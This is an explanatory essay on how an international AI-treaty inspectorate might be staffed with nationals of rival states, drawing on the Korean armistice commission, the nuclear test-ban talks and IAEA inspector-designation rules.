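# Staffing an international AI inspectorate with nationals of rival states

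## What AI inspectors would see, and why their nationality matters

Agreements to limit a weapon or a technology often include ways to check that the parties comply. Governments do part of the checking from a distance, with satellites and spies. The rest requires people to enter a factory, laboratory or base and report what they see. A body of such people is an inspectorate, and the state on whose territory they work is the inspected state. No inspectorate for artificial intelligence exists. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), an analysis of arms-control treaties that grew out of an April 2026 workshop, treats both the AI treaty and the organisation to police it as still to be built.

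An AI inspectorate for the United States and China would be hard to staff. If Washington signed an agreement to limit AI development, it would most want Americans inspecting Chinese data centres, because it could trust them to report a violation and to report it to Washington. Beijing would least want to admit Americans, for much the same reasons. The same problem would arise with Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Third-country nationals, meaning citizens of neither rival, are easier for the host to accept but harder for the other side to rely on. Qualified inspectors from third countries may also be scarce, since many of the engineers who know how to build the largest models work for American or Chinese companies.

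Governments already sort people by nationality, though it is a crude guide to loyalty. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar "foreign nationals" from Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On its face, such a rule excludes Swiss inspectors as well as Chinese ones.

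### Four tasks, from counting chips to examining weights

How much an inspector's nationality matters depends on what they inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's AI effort without the rival's help, such as its investment in chips and electric power. It cannot reliably learn in detail what the rival's computers are doing. That requires the inspected state's cooperation, which could involve four different jobs for an inspector, each exposing more than the one before.

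The mildest form of inspection is counting chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, so an agreement might oblige each side to declare its data centres and the number of processors in each. Inspectors would count the racks, ask the operator to open a few cabinets and compare serial numbers with the declaration. They would learn little that helps anyone build better AI, because racks look much alike, the features that make a processor fast are far too small to see, and the software running on it is invisible. A trained observer would still remember the make of the chips, the cooling and power arrangements, how densely cables connect the racks and which doors have guards, and some of these details would be more useful to a saboteur than to an engineer.

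Even counting chips is awkward, because Washington restricts which chips China may buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again that same week. An American inspector reading serial numbers in a Chinese data centre would be checking the AI agreement and, intentionally or not, collecting evidence about smuggled chips. A Brazilian inspector would see the same numbers, but the Commerce Department could not simply ask for them.

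Inspectors can count chips to learn what a site could do, but to find out what it did, they need the compute logs, which record which job ran on how many chips and for how long. If an agreement capped the amount of calculation that may go into training one model, inspectors could estimate that amount by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the share of that speed the operators achieve, and the running time, then compare the result with the cap. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for ninety days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

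A competitor would also like to know the inputs to that sum: how large the next model is, when its training will end, and how busy the company keeps its machines. These are only a few numbers, so anyone could memorize them. If the armed forces or an intelligence agency rent time on the same site, the logs may also reveal the pattern of their work. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of several deliberately pessimistic premises, that such agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses.

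Monitoring a cap on computation would not reveal every violation, because an agreement might also forbid certain methods, such as letting an AI system train its own successor without human supervision. The most direct evidence of that would be in the training code and in staff messages about it. Inspections of whole laboratories, which appear in the 2025 and 2026 proposals alongside a draft treaty, could let inspectors read both.

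An inspector can carry away much of the value of training code in memory, whereas most of the value in a data centre is in the equipment. Training code describes methods, and anyone who understands a method from reading the code can reuse it. The description can be very short. One technique, now public, is to have the model answer the same question many times and reward each answer by how far it beats the group's average. A company may use a great deal of computing time to find out that such a simple idea works, and more to find out that others do not, so a remembered list of failures would also save a rival money. Staff messages add names, release plans, security weaknesses and grievances, which an intelligence service could use to decide whom to approach.

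The usual precautions do little against this. The host can have one of its officials escort inspectors and steer them past a closed door, but the escort can't make them forget what they have read. The host also can't ask for less knowledgeable inspectors. Almost anyone can learn to count cabinets in a short course, but judging whether code breaks a rule takes someone who could have written it, and that person could write it again at home. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a related difficulty in AI generally. A chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present, because it has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

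The fourth task is examining model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Inspectors might want to use them to test what the model can do, or to confirm that the model in use is the one the company declared. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. But nobody can memorise them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and a person reading one weight a second would need more than 31,000 years to read them all. An inspector could remember the model's general design, its strengths and weaknesses, and perhaps a trick that makes it ignore its restrictions.

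Theft of the weights would harm the owner most, but a spy relying only on memory would gain more from the code. Copying weights takes a hidden drive, a network connection or hostile software among the testing tools. The host can guard against all of these with searches, sealed rooms and its own computers, whatever the inspector's nationality. But once an inspector has read the code, the host depends largely on that person's discretion.

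### Transparency against security

Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which states believe that the openness needed to show they are complying will make them less secure. They consider it the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they examine. A state that shows nothing gives its rival no reason to believe it is complying, but one that shows everything gives away secrets unrelated to the agreement. More access makes violations harder to hide and espionage easier, often through the same document. For example, a log that proves a training run stayed below the cap also reveals how efficient the run was.

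The risk of disclosing a given piece of information varies with who receives it, so an inspector's nationality affects the trade-off. A government might show a Norwegian inspector a log that it would withhold from a citizen of its main rival. It would be guessing where the information will go next, and it could be wrong about either inspector, since a third-country national can work for a foreign intelligence service and a rival's citizen can be scrupulous.

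States can soften the trade-off by choosing the inspectors differently or by letting them see less. Much technical work goes into the second approach. Harack and colleagues outline a scheme in which states would install special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and set up a further data centre that both sides have verified. This additional data centre would run privacy-preserving computations, which can give an answer such as "below the cap" without disclosing the figures behind it. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

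That is a forecast about equipment that states have yet to install. Even with it, each side would still need experts it trusts to examine the hardware and code inside the shared data centre, or it would have no grounds for believing the answers. There could also be many sites to inspect. The same study assumes that companies will be able to spread the training of one model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case checking only the giant ones would leave a gap. The equipment might, however, shift inspectors' attention from the laboratory's own code to devices built to be examined. If it worked, a Chinese or American inspector would be a much smaller risk to the host.

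### Who employs the inspectors

Parties to past treaties have staffed inspections in three ways, according to a classification that Andersson Sundén and colleagues apply to a treaty database at Uppsala University in Sweden. In party-on-party inspection, each party sends its own officials to the other's sites, as the Americans and Soviets did at each other's missile plants. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation with its own inspectors, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In the delegated model, the parties use inspectors from an existing organisation, as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty do with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

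The database holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Party-on-party inspectors account for 95% of the bilateral cases. Inspectors that Andersson Sundén and colleagues call "institutional" account for 4.9% of the bilateral cases and 47.4% of the multilateral ones. They do not define the term, but it presumably covers both the agreement-established and delegated models, since 95% and 4.9% add up to almost 100%. The percentages also seem to refer to mechanisms, and one treaty may contain several. If all 99 were counted, the published figures are possible only if 61 mechanisms were bilateral, 3 of them institutional, and 38 were multilateral, 18 of them institutional.

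Their explanation is mostly practical. Two states can organise visits to each other, but a large membership cannot coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They therefore argue for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty, leaving aside whether relations between Washington and Beijing would permit one. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, the same figures support party-on-party inspection. However, the bilateral agreements named in the analysis are all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% figure may largely reflect the habits of one pair of rivals. It also measures what states agreed to rather than what worked.

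Under party-on-party inspection, every inspector is a citizen of the rival state, which is the most uncomfortable arrangement. An organisation with its own staff must decide which nationals to use as inspectors. It may employ them as international civil servants, whom its rules forbid to take instructions from any government. Or governments may lend it officials on secondment. These officials expect to return, so they have careers at home to think about. Either way, somebody must vet the inspectors by checking their backgrounds, finances, contacts and loyalties before and during employment.

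After hiring an inspector, the organisation must normally designate them, which means assigning them by name to a particular state, usually with that state's consent. A refusal by the state is called an objection. On site, rules of managed access let inspectors check what the agreement covers while the host protects other secrets, for instance by covering a screen or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. Designation and managed access are both harder in a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice because one party suspects another of a violation. A challenge inspection also requires someone willing to make the accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to accuse suspected violators backed by a great power.

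### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments are still far from negotiating any of this. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to its staffing by generalist diplomats and White House officials, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over the most advanced models. It finds that both governments still lack an institution with both technical capacity and authority, which suggests that either side would struggle today to name even its own experts for an inspectorate.

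Talks revived with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported, without naming its source, that the two sides had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman made the more modest claim that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, which adds that Bessent had already said the same. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Beijing gave no timetable and Washington at first issued no matching statement.

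China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

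Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Neither arrangement provides for on-site checks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not even specify who would staff the incident channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It named three possible topics, none of them inspection: a common grading of risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a wider international framework. It also called for some sanction for failing to report an incident.

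Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That is a bad sign for an inspectorate of international civil servants, though perhaps less so for a bilateral one.

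UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, reported that the exchange due by November was scheduled for the 27th. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day. The two presidents are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

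## Korea and the nuclear test-ban talks: two formulas for balancing nationalities, 1953 to 1961

The United States and China have been bound by an inspection agreement before. On 27 July 1953, the commanders of the American-led United Nations Command, the North Korean army and the Chinese People's Volunteers (the name under which China fought) signed the armistice that stopped the Korean War. South Korea, whose president wanted to fight on, did not sign.

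In the Korean armistice, both sides promised not to build up their forces. They could exchange soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month, and replace lost or worn-out weapons with others of the same type, but only through ten named ports of entry, five on each side. The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953) created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch the ports and investigate suspected violations elsewhere. North Korea and China had proposed using outsiders instead of having the two sides carry out inspections themselves, according to a former adviser to the United Nations Command quoted in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006).

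### Two neutrals for each side

The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both in the Soviet bloc. All four counted as neutral because the armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not joined the fighting. Poland was not neutral in the ordinary sense. The historian Hańderek (2023) points out in *PRL na straży pokoju w Korei* that Poland had sent aid to North Korea, taken in 1,200 Korean orphans and repeated the false claim that the United States had started the war.

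Each of the four countries appointed one senior officer to the commission. The commission could act only when equal numbers from each pair were present, and nobody had a casting vote, so a two-to-two tie blocked any decision.

The commission's inspection teams had the same balance. There were twenty at first, each with at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. If a team split up, each group had to include at least one officer from each pair. Ten teams were stationed at the ports of entry: Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan in the South, and Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju in the North. The other ten were mobile and waited near the commission's headquarters, close to Panmunjom on the front line, until someone alleged a violation.

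The inspectors were mostly serving officers and were in effect on secondment from their governments. Under the rules on the commission, the four governments chose the officers. Neither side had a right to refuse a named officer, and nobody was required to vet one.

The armistice also protected the inspected side's secrets through an early form of managed access. Inspectors could check aircraft, tanks and guns closely enough to see whether they were reinforcements, but they could not examine secret designs. The local commander supplied drivers, interpreters and radio operators unless the four countries preferred to bring their own. Poland and Czechoslovakia did, and sent about 300 people each, compared with 75 from Sweden and 96 from Switzerland, by Jonsson's figures. The Czechoslovaks expected a hostile reception in the South, so their equipment included 600 hand grenades, according to Tomek's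 *Changes of the Czechoslovak Delegation in the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*.

### What the teams saw

Inspectors in the North saw very little. They had to give two hours' notice, could look only at shipments the North Koreans had announced, and could not read the original transport documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. In November 1953 the head of the Swedish delegation visited Sinuiju with an inspection party of about thirty. They found many boxes of apples at one railway station and some scrap metal at the next.

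The two sides' own declarations were just as uneven. By the end of February 1954, the United Nations Command had reported bringing 2,434 combat aircraft into Korea and taking 2,838 out, while the other side had reported none in either direction. The other side had also declared only 9,836 arriving soldiers against the Command's 180,364, although the Chinese forces in Korea were at least as large. These figures come from a written parliamentary answer in Hansard by Selwyn Lloyd, then a British Foreign Office minister. Lloyd described three methods of obstruction. The Polish and Czechoslovak members could block a team's departure by voting against it, the North Koreans could deny the team proper access, and the Polish and Czechoslovak officers could refuse to sign an agreed report.

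All three featured in the inspection of Uiju airfield, near the Chinese border. On 12 October 1953 the United Nations Command asked the commission to investigate intelligence that North Korea had brought in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members disputed the need for a visit, and the team arrived on the afternoon of 14 October. It found no crates but saw many new combat aircraft. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight logs, which would have helped to show whether the aircraft had arrived before or after the armistice, but the North Koreans would not produce them. The Czechoslovaks then wanted the commission to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss refused, and the commission sent no report.

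The mixed team had done part of its job, because officers from both camps had seen the aircraft on the airfield. But the formula prevented the commission from making a finding. Under the armistice, an individual inspector could submit his own report, which counted as "informational only". A Swiss officer could tell the Americans what he had seen, but he could not make it the commission's conclusion.

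The deadlock also worked against the northern side. In August 1953 it had asked for an investigation of three prisoner-of-war camps in the South, where it said the United Nations Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The four members could not agree on what they found there either.

Inspections in the South were better at first, but the head of the Swedish delegation complained that the United Nations Command was careless with its reports on weapons and that its liaison officers did not work well with the teams. The Polish and Czechoslovak members demanded stricter checks in the South than the armistice required. The Swiss government later reported that its delegates and the Swedes had agreed to this, but that the Poles and Czechoslovaks then opposed the same checks in the North. Dodis (1954), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, summarises a letter of May 1954 in which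 the Swedish and Swiss members were still asking for the widest latitude to check movements at the ports. By then the United Nations Command had started to copy the northern restrictions. From April 1954, inspectors in the South had to apply before checking troop movements, and they no longer saw original documents.

Even with fairer voting, weapons could have entered North Korea without passing through its five inspection sites. The Swedish head of delegation thought effective control would take at least a hundred sites on each side. The mobile teams were meant to cover such gaps, but the commission had used only four of the ten by the end of 1953 and later cut their number to six. These teams also needed a majority vote more than the others did.

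### Why the inspectors sided with whoever had named them

The Polish and Czechoslovak officers took instructions from Chinese officers at secret meetings. Tomáš Smetánka, whose *Under Chinese Command* appears in the same conference volume as Tomek's paper, found records of some fifty of these meetings in the Czech Foreign Ministry archives. He estimates that about a hundred took place between August 1953 and June 1954, roughly two a week. A Chinese officer usually opened the meeting, explained the situation and told the delegates what line to take in the commission's session the next day. The two delegations were also to accept or decline together when Americans in the South invited inspectors to parties.

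The minutes show that on the day of the Uiju request, a Chinese officer told the delegates to gain time by arguing that the inspection was unnecessary, but not to delay so openly that the other side could complain. After the visit, a Czechoslovak delegate criticised the Chinese and North Koreans for wasting the time, and the Chinese officer thanked him for the criticism. The delegate said that in 46 hours they could have emptied the airfield of everything but bombed-out planes.

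Officers had good reason to conform. General Bureš, the first head of the Czechoslovak delegation, promoted Chinese and North Korean demands without question, but he also bought a lot at American military stores and let Americans photograph him with them. The Communist Party punished him, and he lost his command. Another Czechoslovak officer, who knew about the secret meetings, attempted suicide and received emergency treatment at an American medical facility. According to a Czechoslovak report, the Chinese delegates wanted him either moved, even if he did not survive, or kept from talking "by other means".

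Writers disagree about how far the Swedes and Swiss did the same for the Americans. Smetánka quotes another Czech writer, Švamberk, who thought that in many respects they stood up for the United Nations Command much as the other two did for the North. Smetánka says the archive shows Švamberk was wrong, but Czech files could hardly contain what Swiss officers and Americans said to each other privately. Dodis itself describes Switzerland and Sweden as neutral representatives of the southern side.

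Sweden and Switzerland, the United Nations Command's nominees to the commission, often agreed with the Command but did not obey it. Both governments came to think the commission useless, and in April 1954 both warned that they might leave, which suited Washington. But when Washington pressed them to resign, they refused because they did not want to damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1956 they were preparing to accept a Chinese and North Korean proposal that the Americans opposed, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956). Poland and Czechoslovakia, the other side's nominees, often agreed with their side and also obeyed it, at least in the first year.

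In response to the Swedish and Swiss warnings, Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai summoned the generals in August 1954 and told them to keep the commission alive, so that the Americans would take the blame if it collapsed. The Polish and Czechoslovak members were to give it plenty of work, be friendlier to the Swedes and Swiss, and relieve their boredom in the North. The next month all four delegations agreed on a joint report for the first time. The inspectors' nationalities and rules had not changed, and they cooperated because a government had told them to.

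North Korea never fully trusted even its own nominees, Czechoslovakia and Poland. According to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, internal Czechoslovak reports describe false information and poor assistance from the North Koreans. After China and the Soviet Union fell out in the 1960s, Czechoslovak delegates cautiously began refusing to pass on North Korean accusations against the United Nations forces. When communism ended in Czechoslovakia and Poland, North Korea wanted both countries off the commission. It refused to accept the Czech Republic as Czechoslovakia's successor in 1993, and in 1995 it drove out the Polish delegation by threatening to cut off its electricity, water and food.

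Choosing inspectors from countries outside the dispute therefore did little to make them impartial when their governments could give them orders. Washington and Beijing would face the same problem if each nominated friendly countries to staff an AI inspectorate, particularly if the inspectors stayed on their governments' payrolls.

### Spying, and the end of the inspections

The Americans accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of spying, and they were right about the Poles. Poland placed intelligence officers in its delegation, mostly from military intelligence, who used their postings in southern ports to study where American troops were and how they were armed. Hańderek writes that nearly a hundred of the thousand or more Poles who served on the mission during the Cold War worked for military intelligence. The mission also gave them a chance to assess Americans, Swedes and Swiss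 as possible recruits. In the late 1970s one Polish officer was treating his Swiss counterpart as an operational contact.

The commission worked in English, which few reliable communists spoke, so Poland sent Jan Hajdukiewicz, an interpreter who did not belong to the party. In September 1953, he asked an American officer for asylum instead of boarding his plane back from an inspection in the South. Poland then looked more closely at its interpreters and removed several. This was the only vetting of inspectors that the Korean sources describe, and it tested loyalty to Poland. An AI inspectorate short of qualified people would also be tempted to relax its other requirements.

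The spying gave the commission's opponents a good argument. South Korea had never accepted the commission as neutral. On 31 March 1954 demonstrators in Pusan fired pistols at members of the Czechoslovak delegation, and the next day a crowd in Kunsan threw stones at the barracks where the Poles lived. Hańderek argues in *The activities of Polish military intelligence* (2025) that Seoul and Washington used the espionage to curb the commission's work.

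The Americans had other reasons to want the commission gone. In January 1955 the head of the United Nations Command recommended abolishing it because it hampered his military activities. The Americans believed that the North was rearming unseen while inspectors in the South held them to the rules. They also wanted newer weapons in Korea. In June 1957, a year after the inspections ended, they also suspended the ban on reinforcing weapons.

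The four countries cut back the inspection system before the Americans closed it. In August 1955 the United Nations Command agreed to reduce the fixed teams from five to three on each side. The Swedes and Swiss then proposed moving those teams to the demilitarised zone. China and North Korea refused, and in January 1956 they proposed keeping one team on each side, which could visit the other ports when required. Washington objected that it would have to close all but one of its ports of entry or face constant demands to inspect the others.

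On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the case, the Command called this a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other party had broken. In a statement recorded in Hansard (1956), the British government agreed and blamed the Chinese and North Koreans for "systematic frustration" of the commission. Jonsson finds the legal argument weak, because the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement. Among Washington's allies, Belgium had opposed any unilateral step that looked like a departure from the armistice, and the Dutch representative had wanted some kind of control to continue.

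The northern side offered to withdraw the teams temporarily if it could keep the right to send periodic inspections to the South. *Expulsion in Korea*, a contemporary newspaper report in Papers Past, records that the United Nations Command rejected this on 4 June. Shortly after midnight on 9 June, the commission ordered the remaining teams out of both North and South, and they were back in Panmunjom by 12 June. The commission survived with a few dozen people, who read whatever reports the two sides chose to send.

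### The test-ban talks: thirds in the posts and at the top

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva. To enforce it, they discussed a network of control posts, permanent stations with instruments to detect the shock waves and other traces of an explosion. Some posts would be on the three powers' own territory. The staff could switch off an instrument or lose a recording, so their nationality mattered as much as the quality of the equipment.

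The Soviet Union first offered posts staffed mainly by citizens of the host country, with a few foreigners to watch them. The Americans and British called this self-inspection, since Soviet technicians would record Soviet explosions. The Soviets feared that a station full of Westerners deep inside their country would be a base for spying. The talks moved towards a compromise in which Western countries, the Soviet side and other countries would each supply a third of the technical staff.

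If a post had thirty specialists divided equally among three groups, each group would have ten, enough to keep three people beside the instruments on each of three daily shifts. Two or three foreign observers would be too few to do that. Staff at a control post also have less to vote on than the officers in Korea did. Their main job is to record what the instruments detect, and a Soviet technician who disliked a reading could not easily remove it with an American and a Swede in the room.

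However, the formula did not settle who counted as "other", and any modern roster built on thirds would also need someone to decide this. If each side could fill half of the last third with its allies, the post would look much like a Korean inspection team.

The harder dispute was over who would run the organisation. The negotiators had been working towards a single administrator, but in 1961 the Soviet Union demanded three, one Western, one Soviet and one neutral, who could act only if all agreed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed a similar arrangement for the United Nations in 1960, after accusing its Secretary-General of siding with the West in the Congo. He told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in 1961 that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. His fear was reasonable, and his own allies had supplied some of the best evidence for it in Korea. The Americans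 and British nevertheless rejected the plan because it would have given Moscow a veto over the inspectors' daily work.

Dividing a control post's staff into thirds lets any one honest group expose a false record, but dividing a leadership that must act unanimously into thirds lets any one group stop an inspection. The Korean commission had the second problem throughout, because its evenly divided board decided whether its mixed teams went out and what they had found. An inspectorate could keep the mixed teams and avoid the deadlock by letting one official send them out, or by giving neutral members of the board the deciding votes, but each rival would have to accept that it could be overruled.

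The Soviet Union and the West never settled that question. They came much closer to agreeing on the thirds formula for control posts than on the three-headed administration, which remained a Soviet demand, but they never signed the treaty that was to contain both. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that provided for no inspectors. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect from abroad.

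## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspectors each state may refuse

Unlike the two sides in Korea, a state that has agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may refuse any individual inspector without giving a reason, but it must let some inspectors in. The Agency, founded in Vienna in 1957, employs its own inspectors as international civil servants.

The Agency's inspections, which it calls safeguards, are largely bookkeeping. A state declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras so they can tell if anyone diverts it to weapons. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, including the United States, China and Russia, open only the sites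 they volunteer. The United States and China therefore both have experience with these inspectors, but not at the sites they most want to protect.

### From a job advertisement to a nuclear plant

The Agency advertises for inspectors like any other employer. IAEA's *Job Description* (2025), a notice for a mid-ranking safeguards inspector, appeared on an ordinary Austrian job site. The Agency received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy over the two years to June 2025, according to its Director General's report, *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (IAEA, 2025).

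Under the Agency's founding Statute, the paramount criterion for choosing among applicants is "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity". Subject to that, the Director General must pay due regard to what each member contributes and to recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible. The Statute reserves no places for any nationality.

Candidates for the inspectorate then go before the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states on which the United States, China and Russia in practice always sit. This step dates from June 1961. For a year before that, the Board had refused to treat the inspectorate as settled because its members had not agreed where the inspectors should come from. Under the compromise in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Director General recommends applicants to the Board and appoints them only after it approves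 them. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, so no single government can block an appointment.

An appointed inspector has no right to enter a country until designated for it, and each government can veto designations for its own country. The Statute had required only that the Agency consult the state before designating an inspector, but the 1961 rules required the state's consent. The Director General writes to the government with the inspector's name, nationality and grade and certifies that the person is qualified. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it objects, then or at any later time, the Director General must propose someone else.

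The 1961 rules were a guide for negotiators and had no legal force until a particular agreement adopted them. For non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the binding version comes from a model agreement of the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 requires the Agency to secure the state's consent. Paragraph 85 keeps the 30-day limit but allows the Director General to designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so a government can hold up an inspector by not answering. If a government later asks the Agency to withdraw an inspector, the Director General must comply.

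In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and reverses the effect of a state's silence. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Agency tells the state that the Board has approved an inspector, and the inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months. The state can still refuse anyone, but it must do so explicitly. The protocol treats a registered letter as received seven days after posting, so the state cannot delay by claiming that the letter never came. The state must also issue any visa within a month of the request, and the visa must allow repeated entries for at least a year.

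By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force. The nuclear-weapon states may choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, so the versions in force for the United States, China and Russia may omit some.

Before most visits, the Agency also sends the host the inspectors' names, with between 24 hours' and a week's notice. The host may have its officials escort the inspectors, provided the escorts do not delay or obstruct the work. It may also restrict some of their access, an arrangement called managed access, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. The Agency may make some routine visits without warning, but only with designated inspectors, so the host has already had a chance to object to each of them.

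A government could abuse its right to refuse inspectors by rejecting one candidate after another. If the refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board, which considers "appropriate action". The rules do not define that phrase or say how many refusals would justify it. The Board can eventually declare that it is unable to verify that a state has diverted no material, and report the state to the UN Security Council. But a government that rejects the best candidates and accepts enough mediocre ones can argue that it is not impeding inspections, because they are all taking place on schedule.

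### Who works for the Agency, and who vets them

On 1 June 2025 the Agency had 1,136 regular professional staff, of whom 98 were American (8.6%), 44 Russian (3.9%) and 39 Chinese (3.4%). France had 69, Austria 62 and Britain 61. These figures come from the IAEA staffing report, which counts inspectors together with scientists, lawyers and managers, so the shares among inspectors alone could be quite different.

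The number of inspectors is uncertain. An undated IAEA brochure gives a figure of around 275, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. The figures may differ because they come from different dates or count different staff as inspectors. The IAEA reports that its whole safeguards department, including technicians and analysts, had 858 staff from 95 countries in 2022.

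Recruiting on merit has not given the IAEA a staff whose nationalities match members' contributions to the budget. In 2025 the Far East had 52 fewer staff than its contributions would warrant and North America had 31 fewer, while Western Europe supplied a third of the professionals. The top of the organisation looks more like a political bargain, with the six deputies to the Director General coming from China, France, Italy, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Sixteen governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, also had arrangements to send and pay for young professionals. An AI inspectorate that hired only on merit might well end up with a mix of nationalities that neither Washington nor Beijing would have chosen.

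The Agency's rules require little of the vetting that a security service would do. The Statute forbids staff to disclose the Agency's confidential information. The Additional Protocol requires a regime for protecting secrets, including conditions of employment on confidentiality and procedures for alleged breaches. But neither these texts nor the designation rules require anyone to investigate an inspector's finances, family or foreign contacts. The Agency can check diplomas and references, but it has no police or intelligence service, so it would depend on governments for deeper checks.

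In practice the closest scrutiny may come from the inspected state, which receives the inspector's name and nationality and has weeks or months to investigate, using its own intelligence service if it wishes. This protects the host against an inspector who might spy on it, but does not protect the other parties against one who might be lenient with the host or secretly in its pay. A government that had recruited an inspector would have no reason to object to the designation. Other governments have a say only when the Board approves the inspector, which happens before the inspector is assigned to a particular country.

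### Iraq before 1981

Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the standard example of a state that picked friendly inspectors. France was building the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad when Israel bombed it on 7 June 1981. Later that month Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an Agency inspector, told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites since 1976.

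Richter's claim is plausible. The rules allowed Iraq to refuse everyone else, and it had a treaty of friendship with Moscow. It might not have needed to refuse many people, since an agency may stop proposing candidates it expects a state to reject. However, Richter was arguing a case against the Agency, and if he was right about the nationalities, then he, as an American, had not inspected the sites himself during those years. His testimony is reasonable evidence of who went to Iraq but much weaker evidence of how well they worked, and the Soviet Union had no obvious wish for Iraq to have a bomb.

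After the 1991 Gulf War, UN and Agency inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex the Agency had been visiting for years. Inspectors of other nationalities would probably have missed it too, because routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 covered declared nuclear material at agreed points in declared facilities. A Canadian or a Swede would have gone to the same rooms as a Hungarian. The Additional Protocol, largely a response to this failure, dealt mainly with access.

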